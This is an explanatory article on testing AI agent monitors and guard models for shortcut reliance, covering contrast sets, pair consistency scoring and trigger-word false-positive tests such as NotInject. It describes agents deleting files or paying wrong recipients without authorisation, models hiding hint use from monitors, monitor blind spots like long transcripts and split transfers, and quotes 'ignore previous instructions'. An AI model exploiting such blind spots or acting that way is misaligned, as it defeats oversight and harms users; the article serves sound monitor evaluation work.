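# Testing whether AI monitors rely on shortcuts: contrast sets, paraphrase, red-team policies and held-out attacks

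## What is a shortcut in a monitor, and why can ordinary test accuracy hide it?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. The transcript of its run records the user's instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and sometimes its written reasoning. A monitor is another model that reads all or part of the transcript and judges whether the agent misbehaved. Guard models and safety judges similarly assess single prompts and answers.

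Suppose an agent manages a shared disk. On Monday a user writes, "Delete everything in the archive folder older than two years." The agent lists the files, runs a deletion command and reports how much space it freed. On Tuesday another user asks only how much space the old files take up, and the agent runs the same command on the same kind of files. Monday's run is harmless and Tuesday's is misbehaviour, because only Monday's user asked for the deletion, several steps earlier in the transcript. A monitor that flags every deletion would catch Tuesday's misbehaviour but would also wrongly flag Monday's run.

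Monitors of this kind are already in commercial use. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier in the company's programming tool that checks each tool call for destructive actions, such as mass deletion of files, before the call runs. Anthropic has since turned this check on by default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

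### Scores and error rates

A monitor usually returns a suspicion score, for example between 0 and 1. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes one way to get such a score. A judge model must answer SUCCESS or FAIL, and the score comes from the probability it assigns to each word. The operator then picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every transcript that scores above it.

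Suppose a monitor gives four misbehaving transcripts scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four misbehaving transcripts, a detection rate of 75%, and one of the five harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises the detection rate to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random misbehaving transcript scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. Here the misbehaving transcript scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

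A monitor's detection rate means little without its false-positive rate. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a monitor small enough to run on a phone, where it checks each action of an agent that taps through apps. Before the monitor was trained, its underlying model of 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) stopped 64.5% of violations at the decisive step, but it also blocked 75.7% of the harmless runs at least once.

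### How a small monitor learns

Training raised the share of violations stopped to 76.2% and cut the share of harmless runs blocked to 15.7%. It had two stages, as does the training of several other small monitors.

Zhang and colleagues first trained the monitor, a small model, to reproduce the output of a stronger teacher model. The teacher, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote a rationale and a verdict for each of 21,605 steps from agent runs. Its long prompt was full of rules about particular apps, but the small model got a much shorter prompt and had to learn those rules from the examples. Teachers make mistakes, and developers sometimes filter them out. The procedure in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), for example, discards every teacher output whose decision contradicts the known label. Some monitors get only supervised training on labelled examples, like the 4-billion-parameter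 model in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), whose training corpus held 153,581 samples.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The monitor produces several answers to the same transcript, and each answer receives a reward. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In *MobileGrail*, a correct safety verdict received +1 and a wrong one −1, with a further reward for blocking or allowing the action at the right time. The labels were unusually good because the test apps recorded what each action had done.

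Good labels do not settle how the monitor reaches its verdicts, however. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, put the point in one line of algebra. Let the monitor read a transcript $x$ and write a reason $r$ and a verdict $v$, and let the reward be 1 if $v$ equals the correct verdict $v^*$ and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then

$$\sum_{r} \pi(r, v^* \mid x) = \pi(v^* \mid x),$$

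where $\pi$ is the probability that the monitor gives to an output. The reason has dropped out. Two monitors that reach the correct verdict equally often collect the same reward, whatever they write on the way.

Suppose that in the training data every agent that deleted files without permission also wrote the word "anyway", and no other agent did. One monitor compares the deletion with the user's request, and another looks for "anyway". They give the same verdict on every training transcript and earn the same rewards, so training does not favour the monitor that checks permission. Reinforcement learning after imitation does not correct this either, because when all the answers in a group are correct, none beats the average and the model does not change. Zhang and colleagues found that after imitation, 90% of their 2-billion-parameter model's groups on harmless steps consisted entirely of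 "allow", the correct verdict. A cue learned during imitation would survive in those groups as long as it kept producing correct verdicts.

One response is to reward a judge's reasons as well as its verdict. *R-Align* (2026) gives a reward only when the verdict is right and another model approves the analysis, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons. Sun and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same source data with and without a signal for the quality of its reasons. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of judges, was 76.2% with the signal and 73.5% without. These three works study judges that choose the better of two answers, not monitors of agents, but the algebra is the same for both. A good written reason also may not be what produced the verdict. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues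 (2026) found that a reward for matching keywords let their guard model score highly even when it labelled a prompt harmful and then argued that it was harmless. They replaced that reward with a check that the label and explanation agree. But a monitor that decides by the word "anyway" and then writes a sensible paragraph about permission would pass this check.

### Shortcuts and the random split

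A rule like "look for 'anyway'" is called a shortcut, a term from research on image recognition and other uses of neural networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions, such as real use. The paper's toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location. People would use shape, but shape and location fit the training pictures equally well. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

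A shortcut in a monitor is a decision rule based on cues. A cue is a surface feature of the transcript, such as a particular word or the text's format, length or tone, that can change without changing the correct verdict. The rule works on data like the training data but fails when the cue no longer correlates with misbehaviour.

Ordinary testing does not distinguish a monitor that relies on a shortcut from one that detects the intended behaviour. Developers usually shuffle the collected transcripts, train on most of them and test on the rest. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because shuffling spreads every peculiarity of the collection evenly across both parts. Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts of file deletion, half of them unauthorised, and the word "anyway" occurs in 490 of the unauthorised ones and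 10 of the others. A rule that flags every transcript containing "anyway" is right on 980 of them. On a random fifth set aside for testing, it will be wrong about 4 times in 200, which gives a detection rate near 98%, a false-positive rate near 2% and an AUROC near 0.98. A bigger test set from the same collection would only measure these figures more precisely. If the monitor then faces an agent that deletes files without authorisation but never writes "anyway", its detection rate is zero. Exposing the rule requires test data that differ systematically from the training data, such as transcripts from a source that was left out of training entirely.

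Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, measured the effect by adding a cue to the training data. He trained two models of about a billion parameters to classify sentences by sentiment, and in up to 99% of the training sentences he put negative ones in capitals and positive ones in lower case. At 99%, Llama 3.2 1B was almost always right on test sentences with the same pattern, but its accuracy on unaltered sentences was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% for the same model trained without the cue. A different cue did less harm. When "Speaker 1" marked the positive sentences and "Speaker 2" the negative ones, Gemma 3 1B still reached 84.2% on unaltered text. A cue that predicts the label can therefore become a shortcut, but how much a model relies on it depends on the cue and the model. Singh used one random seed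 and no large models, so his results don't show whether model size matters.

Guard models show a related failure even when no one has planted a cue. Huang and colleagues trained theirs first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. When they drew the harmless prompts for both stages from the same distribution, the reward during reinforcement learning was nearly perfect, but accuracy on harmless test prompts got worse. They now require that some of the harmless datasets used for reinforcement learning do not appear in the imitation stage.

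### Monitors that react to phrases

The closest evidence on monitors themselves comes from Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*. CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They gave six reasoning models, from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from four sets covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science and everyday morals. Each prompt included one of eight kinds of hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", or a metadata field containing the supposed solution. They counted following the hint as misbehaviour. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then read the question, reasoning and answer and decided whether the model had misbehaved.

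The monitor rarely missed cases where the model followed the hint, but it often flagged cases where the model didn't. For the reasoning model Qwen3-14B, in an estimated 2.3% of cases the model followed the hint and the monitor did not flag it. In an estimated 54.7%, the model kept its original answer and the monitor flagged it anyway. Yang and colleagues conclude that such monitors respond more to local language patterns than to the misbehaviour as a whole. In one of their cases, the model notes that the metadata gives C as the answer but may be wrong, and keeps its own answer, B. A monitor still flags it for relying on the metadata.

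Both percentages are products of averages (the overall flag rate times the share of unchanged answers, for example), not counts of cases in which both things happened, so they don't measure how accurately the monitor flagged responses. The monitor did over-flag, however. In the larger models, roughly a fifth of answers changed to the hinted one. Combined with the published figures, that puts the flag rate for Qwen3-14B near 89% and the share of unchanged answers near 62%, so at least about half of all responses must have been flagged even though the answer was unchanged.

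The explanation is less certain than the observation because it rests on a reading of failed cases and a correlation in which more accurate models drew more false alarms. The monitor may also have followed its instructions too literally, since they listed metadata hints and appeals to authority among the signs of misbehaviour. Other monitors made different errors under the same conditions. GPT-4o-mini raised the most false alarms, while GPT-5-nano raised few but missed more misbehaviour. Establishing that a mention of metadata caused the flag would require removing only that mention and running the monitor again.

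### Cues and evidence

Some revealing phrases are legitimate evidence rather than cues. If Tuesday's agent writes, "The user only asked about disk space, but I will delete the files," that is an admission, and a monitor is right to use it. The deletion would be just as unauthorised without the admission. But the admission is about the act itself, so it would count against the agent in any collection of transcripts, whereas "anyway" goes with misbehaviour only by accident in this one. Claims in the agent's own favour deserve less credit. The judge in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, for example, is instructed that the agent's claims of success are not evidence.

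A monitor that relies only on admissions is unreliable, because they are often missing. Yang and colleagues estimate that when a planted message told Qwen3-4B that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the model used that answer without acknowledging the hint in about 45% of cases. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models that learn to exploit a flawed reward while their written reasoning remains mostly about what the prompt asked. Some monitors never see what the agent says. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and the tool outputs before its classifier in Claude Code reads the transcript, leaving the user's messages and the tool calls.

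For the deleted files, the decisive evidence is what the user asked for and what the agent ran. Zhang and colleagues tested how much such evidence matters on 35 pairs of steps. In each pair, the agent performs the same action, once with the user's authorisation and once without. A version of their monitor that carried forward a record of what the user had authorised judged both steps correctly in 22 pairs, while a version without that record did so in 7.

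Four kinds of test are meant to show whether a monitor relies on a shortcut. A contrast set changes only the detail in a transcript that determines the correct verdict. A paraphrase changes the wording but not the behaviour. A red-team policy generates new attacks against the same monitor, under the same definition of misbehaviour. A held-out attack family changes the kind of attack at test time but keeps the training method the same.

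## How is a contrast set of agent transcripts built, and what does the score mean?

Monday's and Tuesday's deletions form a small contrast set. The command is the same on both days, so a monitor cannot get both right by reacting to the command alone. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed contrast sets in language-understanding research to address test sets that share the peculiarities of their training data.

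Gardner and colleagues give the example of SNLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in the examples where it does follow. A model can exploit this pattern without understanding either sentence. Language is too varied for anyone to fill every such gap, so they test small neighbourhoods around individual test items.

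### The original method

Take a test item $x$, a measure $d$ of the distance between two inputs, and a small number $\epsilon$. The local decision boundary around $x$ is the set

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\},$$

that is, all the inputs $x'$ close to $x$, together with their correct labels $y'$. A contrast set is any sample from it, usually of inputs whose correct label differs from that of $x$. In practice an expert's judgement replaces $d$: the new text should be similar to the old one but different in a way that matters. One dataset pairs sentences with photographs, and one of its sentences truthfully describes two chow dogs facing each other. The editors changed "chow dogs" to "cats", which made the sentence false. Nearly every word survives such an edit, so any cue in the original is still there, now attached to the opposite label.

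The editors should be the people who know the task best, and they should work without seeing any model's output, because otherwise their edits drift towards that model's quirks. This matters when comparing two monitors, since keeping pairs because one monitor failed on them would make the other look better than it is. A contrast edit changes the correct answer, regardless of how any model responds, whereas an adversarial example changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand, though grammatical parsing took about 15 minutes per example. Editing an agent transcript with a dozen tool results is unlikely to be quicker.

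Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten existing datasets and tested a model at or near the best of its day on each. Every model scored lower on the edited items, with drops ranging from 4.6 points, on a task about whether an opinion supports a claim, to 25.7 points on DROP, which asks questions that need counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. To check whether the edited items were simply harder, team members who had not written the edits took the test on four of the datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, compared with 4.6 to 15.2 for the models on the same four. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so the size of these drops doesn't predict how much today's monitors would lose.

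A contrast set can show that a model is wrong about the task but not that it is right, a limit acknowledged in the paper that introduced contrast sets. If a monitor clears Tuesday's run, its decision boundary is wrong near that run. If it judges both days correctly, it has only passed the versions that somebody wrote down, and it might still be checking whether the user's request contains the word "delete". That rule works for Monday and Tuesday but fails on a third version, in which the user writes, "Don't delete anything, just tell me how much space the old files take up." Each transcript added to the set can expose another such rule, but no finite set exposes them all. The score is therefore an upper bound on how well the monitor's boundary matches the correct one.

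### Scoring by the pair

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the monitor judges every member correctly, including the original. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of transcripts, all of which mention credentials. In the harmless transcript of each pair, the agent logs in with a password the user gave it for the job. In the misbehaving one, it sends that password to a stranger. A monitor that flags every mention of credentials flags all 200 transcripts, so it judges 50% of transcripts correctly (its item accuracy) but gets none of the pairs fully right. A monitor that flips a coin also has an item accuracy of about 50%, but it gets both transcripts right in about 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the pairs.

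More generally, let $a$ be the detection rate on the misbehaving members and $f$ the false-positive rate on the harmless ones. Then

$$\max(0,\; a - f) \;\le\; \text{consistency} \;\le\; \min(a,\; 1 - f).$$

Consistency can be no higher than the detection rate $a$ or the share of harmless members correctly passed, $1-f$, whichever is lower. It can be no lower than $a-f$, because false alarms can spoil at most a share $f$ of the pairs. With $a$ at 90% and $f$ at 10%, consistency must lie between 80% and 90%. With both at 50%, it can lie anywhere from 0 to 50%, so we can infer almost nothing about it from the item scores.

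This helps in interpreting benchmarks that score each transcript separately. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 agent transcripts, about half of them unsafe, built by producing safe and unsafe variants of the same scenarios. Its summary score is F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-235B had nearly equal F1 scores, 61.9% and 60.8%, but the published accuracy and detection rates imply that Llama flagged about 98% of the safe transcripts and Qwen about 45%. Flagging every transcript would have given an F1 of 66%, higher than either model's. If every transcript had its counterpart in the set, Llama would have classified both transcripts correctly in at most 2% of pairs, and Qwen in 18% to 55%. GPT-5.4, which had the best F1 at 76.7%, would have done so in 48% to 60% of pairs.

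Consistency can fall below what coin-flipping would give. For the parsing dataset, Gardner and colleagues edited sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where "with" belongs to "talks", into "They demanded talks with great urgency", where it belongs to "demanded". The parser scored 64.7% on the originals and 46.0% on the edited versions. It got both sentences right in only 17.3% of pairs, compared with the roughly 30% expected if its successes on the two were independent. Gardner and colleagues infer that the parser favours one attachment for a given verb, noun and preposition, and that the rest of the phrase almost never changes its choice. The same pattern in a monitor would suggest a shortcut, because random error pulls consistency towards the product of the two item scores, while a rule that ignores the decisive detail pulls it below that product.

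Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest case among monitors. When they removed the record of what the user had authorised from their phone monitor, the share of violations it stopped fell only moderately, from 82.8% to 73.1%. But this version got only 7 of the 35 pairs of identical actions right. That is 20%, which with so few pairs is not meaningfully different from the 25% expected from coin flips. When a free-form summary of the history replaced the structured record, the monitor got 18 pairs right.

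Consistency scores are comparable only between sets of equal size, because random guessing gets 25% of pairs entirely right but only about 3% of five-member sets. Labelling each set by the type of edit is also useful, because an average can hide a specific weakness. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 on edits that added a reasoning step and 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events.

### Edits that change the correct verdict

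Changing what the agent is permitted to do can turn one transcript into its contrasting version, and adding a restriction works equally well. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper on long transcripts, adapts a scenario in which an agent pays the user's debts by bank transfer. In one of its designs, the user allows spending only from a budget category called RESORT, and the misbehaving agent pays $500 out of DINING.

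An editor can instead keep the request the same and change what the agent acts on. For example, the user asks the agent to empty the archive folder, and it empties the projects folder. In a subtle version from Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, the agent sends money to an address that differs by one letter from the one the user gave. In another, the user asks the agent to pay the Logistics Lead, a file names Jake as that person, and the agent pays Olivia. To detect this, a monitor has to connect the request, the file and the payment, which are in separate parts of the transcript.

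Changing the action means the agent does something else to the right object, such as deleting the old files instead of measuring them. In the banking scenario, an agent that may not transfer $9,500 makes three transfers of $3,100, with harmless messages in between. Each step looks ordinary, and only the total of the transfers violates the rule.

The effect is the hardest thing to edit, because the request and the command both stay the same. If the archive folder contains a link to a live database, the same deletion command destroys data that the user never meant to lose. This counts as misbehaviour only if the agent could have known about the link, so an earlier directory listing has to show the link in one version and an ordinary folder in the other. This kind of contrast also occurs in phone apps, where tapping "Send" completes a payment in one app and opens a confirmation screen in another.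 Zhang and colleagues label an action unsafe only if it commits the violation. A monitor that reads no tool outputs, like Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, would receive identical inputs for such a pair and could not get both right.

Changing one action in a transcript means changing everything that depends on it. If the agent now deletes the projects folder, the listing before the deletion, the count of removed files, the space freed and the closing report must all change. Otherwise the misbehaving version contains a contradiction, such as a file that the agent deleted in step 4 and opened in step 9, and a monitor can score well by spotting contradictions. The agent's messages may also need editing. If the benign version includes "As you asked, I have removed the old files", keeping that sentence in the misbehaving version adds a lie to the original offence. A neutral report such as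 "Removed 212 files", with the correct count, works in both versions.

The safest way to get consistent results is to execute the edited run in a sandbox, a closed copy of the system where actions can't cause real damage, and record what comes back. Execution also shows what the agent did, which is half of the label. Zhang and colleagues built 32 phone apps whose servers log every change of state, so a payment in the test actually goes through within the app. They keep a run as unsafe only when the log shows an effect beyond what the user authorised. The other half of the label is whether the user authorised what the agent did. Deciding that requires either a written rule ("no deletion outside the folder the user named") or a competent reader. Zhang and colleagues use a verifying model and, for the test set, human annotators.

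Li and colleagues used language models to simulate all tool calls and results, so they could not check the transcripts by running them. Instead, they used a program to check that each tool existed and had its required parameters, and a model to review each transcript for plausibility. Five reviewers from their own team then checked all 1,000 transcripts, with two reviewers per transcript and a third for disagreements. They overturned only five of the safe or unsafe verdicts. The reviewers had research backgrounds in agent safety, which probably matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited members of the public to answer multiple-choice questions, 64 of which came from SHADE-Arena, a collection of agent runs with hidden harmful side tasks. The majority answer was right on 42.2% of those 64 questions, against 57.8% for GPT-5-mini.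 Gardner and colleagues showed that people pass their contrast sets, but a similar check for agent transcripts needs people who can understand them.

### Four ways to obtain a pair

Editing a finished transcript by hand gives the closest match but takes the most labour. Three alternatives each make the match less close in a different way.

| Method | What the two members share | What else may differ |
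|---|---|---|
| Edit a finished run | Everything but the edit and its consequences | The editor's style, results left uncorrected |
| Cut at one point and regenerate | Everything before the cut | Length and course of the run after the cut |
| Run the same task again | Task, tools and agent | The whole course of the run |
| Insert or remove a block | Everything outside the block | Length, number of tool calls |

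To cut and regenerate, a developer stops a run just before the decisive step and has the agent continue it twice, once towards misbehaviour and once not. The long cases in ATBench also branch from a shared beginning, although simulators write both branches. A planner first drafts a blueprint with the user's task, the tools and the place where the risk enters. An early episode then sets up something, such as a permission, that a later episode depends on. Both variants contain this set-up and diverge at the step where the risk takes effect, when the unsafe agent acts on it and the safe one refuses, checks or otherwise defuses it. In the shorter cases, the safe variant may lack the risk altogether, so the pair is less closely matched. A developer could save effort by stopping at the cut and using the unfinished run as the harmless member, but then every harmless transcript would end abruptly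 and a monitor could identify it from the ending alone.

Rerunning the same task is easy to do in bulk. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without a secret instruction to pursue a side task as well, producing 700 runs from 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios and 3,140 runs from 628 tasks in a second environment. Two runs of one task can differ in many irrelevant ways, so these are more like matched groups than contrast pairs. The secret instruction may also affect everything the agent does from the first step, so the paper scores steps individually. A model judge marks where the side task begins, and the steps before that point count as harmless even in runs with the secret instruction. A detector that reacted merely to the instruction's presence would raise false alarms on those earlier steps.

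Yang, Muhamed and colleagues build each pair from a harmless banking run. They add searches through emails and files until the transcript reaches one of six length ranges, from under 10,000 tokens (word fragments) to over 50,000, and insert a violation at the beginning, middle or end. To make the harmless version, they remove the block containing the violation or, if the violation is a wrong recipient or budget category, restore the correct one. Both versions have the same padding, so any difference in score comes from the violation or from traces of its removal.

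They score each member from 1 to 5 and measure the suspicion gap, the mean score of the misbehaving members minus that of the harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an ordinary monitor, the gap shrank to about zero beyond 50,000 tokens. It stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of violation when one model first extracted the relevant facts into a ledger and another judged only the ledger. The gap is a weaker measure than consistency. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same gap as scores of 2 and 1, but a monitor with a threshold of 3 gets both pairs wrong, because it flags both members of the first pair and neither member of the second.

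The two monitors' prompts also differed, which confounds the comparison between them. The ledger's first stage had a separate prompt for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor's prompt classed actions without explicit authorisation as not suspicious. Paying from the wrong budget category is such an action. A low score on these pairs is evidence that a monitor can't detect the violation only if its instructions define misbehaviour the same way the labels do.

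### Traces of the editing

A contrast set stops old cues from predicting the verdict by including them in both harmless and misbehaving transcripts, but building it can introduce new ones. If an editor always starts from a harmless run and adds the offence, the misbehaving transcripts will be longer. If one model writes the harmless versions and another the misbehaving ones, a monitor can learn to tell the two writers apart. One benchmark's hand-written pairs also turned out to contain a hidden bias of this kind.

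*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI on a guard model for single prompts, describes such an accident. At first the developers translated only the harmful training prompts into other languages. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. The developers now translate both prompts in each pair. They also apply every disguise, such as a role-play frame or an encoding, to harmful and harmless prompts alike.

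The general remedy is to put both members of a pair through the same process. An editor can turn a misbehaving transcript into a harmless one in half of the pairs and do the reverse in the rest. The original can also get a sham edit, a rewording of the same length that doesn't change the verdict, so that both versions have been edited. ATBench avoids having two writers by using one model, Qwen3-235B, to generate all its transcripts.

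Hollinsworth and colleagues train lie detectors called probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. In one part of the training data, each example is a chat with a truthful or a deceptive answer, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". After a truthful answer, "Yes" is honest and "No" is a lie; after a deceptive answer, the labels are reversed. A classifier that sees only the first answer or only the final word is therefore right half the time. Across the whole collection of 163,016 transcripts, they also balance the labels exactly and control for length and number of messages.

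The same crossing works for agents. In two transcripts the user asks the agent to empty the archive folder, and in two others the projects folder. Under each request, the agent empties the archive folder in one transcript and the projects folder in the other. The two runs where it empties the requested folder are harmless, and the other two are misbehaviour. A monitor that reads only the request, or only the command, classifies 50% of the transcripts correctly but never gets all four in a set right.

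A developer can test whether traces remain by training a simple classifier that sees only the suspected traces (length, number of tool calls, punctuation, the identity of the generator) and nothing about permission, target, action or effect. On pairs it was not trained on, its AUROC should be close to 0.5. Suppose the misbehaving member is the longer one in 150 of 200 pairs. A rule that picks the longer transcript is then right in 75% of pairs, so a monitor's score of 78% is almost no evidence that it detects the misbehavior itself. The developer can discard or rebalance pairs until the traces no longer predict which member misbehaves.

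Permission pairs allow a stricter test. With the user's request hidden, the two transcripts should be indistinguishable, so if any classifier can still tell them apart, something besides the permission has changed. If a classifier can't tell them apart, that is some evidence that only the permission changed, but there may be other differences it couldn't detect.

### Training on pairs

Developers also train on such pairs, a practice known as counterfactual data augmentation. They hope the monitor will stop relying on words that appear in both harmful and benign examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* applies this on the largest scale, with 155,769 benign twins in its pool of training prompts. For each narrow category of harmful request, a model writes a harmful prompt and its benign twin in one go, with the same topic, tone and alarming vocabulary. The twin differs only in its purpose, which reflects one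 of nine legitimate angles, including law, history, journalism and forensics. For example, the twin of a harmful prompt about arson might ask how fire investigators recognise an accelerant.

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven public tests of prompt safety, compared with 87.0% for the best of the other open guards tested, which has 7 billion parameters. The developers reported these figures themselves, and the twins were only one of many components of the training. The synthetic prompts also imitated the style of the training portions of at least three of the seven tests, so familiarity with that style may account for part of the lead.

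The evidence for agent transcripts is similar. Li and colleagues generated another 2,000 transcripts with the pipeline used to build ATBench and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them. The model's accuracy rose from 81.0% to 87.6% on R-Judge, an older benchmark which they describe as built from real agent records. R-Judge should not contain the simulator's quirks, so the gain suggests that the model learned more than those quirks. Zhang and colleagues also trained on paired runs. Their 2-billion-parameter monitor stopped 76.0% of violations in apps absent from its training data and 76.7% in apps included in it.

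These results show that monitors trained on sets containing pairs can work on somewhat different data, but not that the pairing was responsible. Testing that would require training the same model twice on equal numbers of transcripts, once with paired harmless transcripts and once with unrelated harmless ones, and comparing the two versions on a new kind of pair. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, Kaushik and colleagues found in 2020 that text classifiers trained on original documents failed on versions edited to reverse the label, and that classifiers trained on the edited versions failed on the originals. Edited data evidently has regularities of its own. Pairing also neutralises only the cues that both members of a pair share, as the guard that treated Chinese text as suspicious demonstrates.

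Training pairs must stay separate from test pairs, and an ordinary random split does not ensure this. It can split a pair, putting Monday's run in the training set and Tuesday's in the test set. A monitor that has memorised Monday's run as harmless will then tend to clear Tuesday's, and its score will be too low. If the training set contains reworded copies of both runs, the monitor can recognise each one, and its score will be too high. In both cases the test measures what the monitor has memorised. A search for duplicates will not catch the problem because the texts differ.

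*HaloGuard 1.0* puts an original prompt, its twin, and all their disguised and translated versions in the same part of the data. Zhang and colleagues use separate scenarios for training and testing and hold back 9 of their 32 apps. Gardner and colleagues don't train their models on any contrast sets. A developer who trains on permission pairs and tests on new permission pairs should still expect an inflated score, because the monitor was trained on that type of edit. Pairs that change the target or the effect would be a harder test.

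## Does harmless text with suspicious words set off the monitor?

A contrast set changes the correct verdict while keeping the cue. The reverse test adds a cue to a harmless transcript, which the monitor should still judge harmless. Suppose Monday's agent, which had permission to delete the old files, also writes, "I will ignore the hidden files and override the default sort order." The deletion is still authorised, so if a monitor cleared the original run but flags this one, the added sentence caused a false alarm.

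Over many transcripts, the measure is the difference between two false-positive rates:

$$\Delta = f_{\text{with cue}} - f_{\text{without cue}}.$$

Suppose a monitor flags 6 of 100 harmless transcripts, and 21 after the word "override" is added to each. The difference, $\Delta$, is 15 percentage points. Without subtracting the original rate, a monitor that flags 90% of everything would seem oversensitive to any word. Inserting a neutral word of similar length instead shows whether "override" caused the extra flags or any insertion would have. If the comparison uses different texts with and without the cue, they should at least match in topic, length and style.

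Tests of this kind are older than agent monitors. HateCheck, a 2021 test suite for hate-speech detectors, includes harmless sentences that quote or negate hateful ones. XSTest checks whether language models refuse safe requests that sound dangerous.

### Building NotInject

A prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text a model will read, such as an email containing the words "ignore previous instructions". Detectors may learn to flag such words instead of recognizing the attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces NotInject, a set of harmless prompts, to measure how much detectors rely on this shortcut.

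They ranked words by frequency in a collection of benign prompts and in a collection of attacks, with rank 1 for the most frequent word. For each word $w$ they computed

$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w),$$

where $R_b$ is the rank among benign prompts and $R_m$ the rank among attacks. A word in 3,000th place among benign prompts and 200th among attacks scores 2,800. GPT-4o-mini removed high-scoring words that it did not associate with attacks. Three people with security expertise rated the rest from 1 to 5, and words with an average above 3 stayed. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two and three of these trigger words, and Li and Liu checked them by hand.

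Because the model wrote the prompts from scratch, they have no versions without the trigger words, and the three groups aren't well matched. Everyday questions fall from 58 of the one-word prompts to 19 of the three-word prompts, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41. If a detector flags more prompts as the number of trigger words increases, the change of topic may be part of the reason.

In 2024, four openly available detectors flagged 43% to 99% of the NotInject prompts, but three of them also flagged 65% to 73% of ordinary harmless prompts. Subtracting each detector's rate on ordinary prompts from its NotInject rate gives a $\Delta$ of 26 to 30 points for all four. ProtectAI v2 had the lowest NotInject rate but the highest $\Delta$, by a small margin. GPT-4o, which Li and Liu prompted to act as a detector, had a $\Delta$ of 4 points.

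Li and Liu also trained their own detector, InjecGuard. They gave a first version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and recorded which ones it classified as attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, and they retrained the detector from scratch with these sentences added. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the detection rate rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. The gain on NotInject is probably inflated, because the same model wrote the added sentences and the test prompts from the same instructions, and the detector may have learned to recognise their shared style.

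### Guards in 2026

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer guard models on NotInject. Granite Guardian flagged 2 of the 113 one-word prompts (1.77%), 6 of the two-word prompts and 12 of the three-word prompts (10.62%). Between the one-word and three-word prompts, the number flagged rose from 0 to 4 for Qwen3Guard, 0 to 3 for Llama Guard 4, 1 to 3 for WildGuard, 0 to 2 for NemoGuard and 0 to 1 for Llama Guard 3. ShieldGemma and the team's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Only Granite Guardian's increase is hard to attribute to chance.

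These figures are weak evidence of progress since 2024, because the guards are meant to detect harmful content, not injected instructions, and so are less likely to treat "ignore" as a cue. Llama Guard 3 had already flagged only 1 of the 339 prompts in Li and Liu's test. A content guard is more likely to react to a word like "kill". On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito", the 2-billion-parameter Granite model flagged 72%, WildGuard 23%, LLaDA-Guard 12% and Llama Guard 3 about 5%. A low false-positive rate therefore holds only for the cues tested, and the word list should come from data similar to the monitor's training data.

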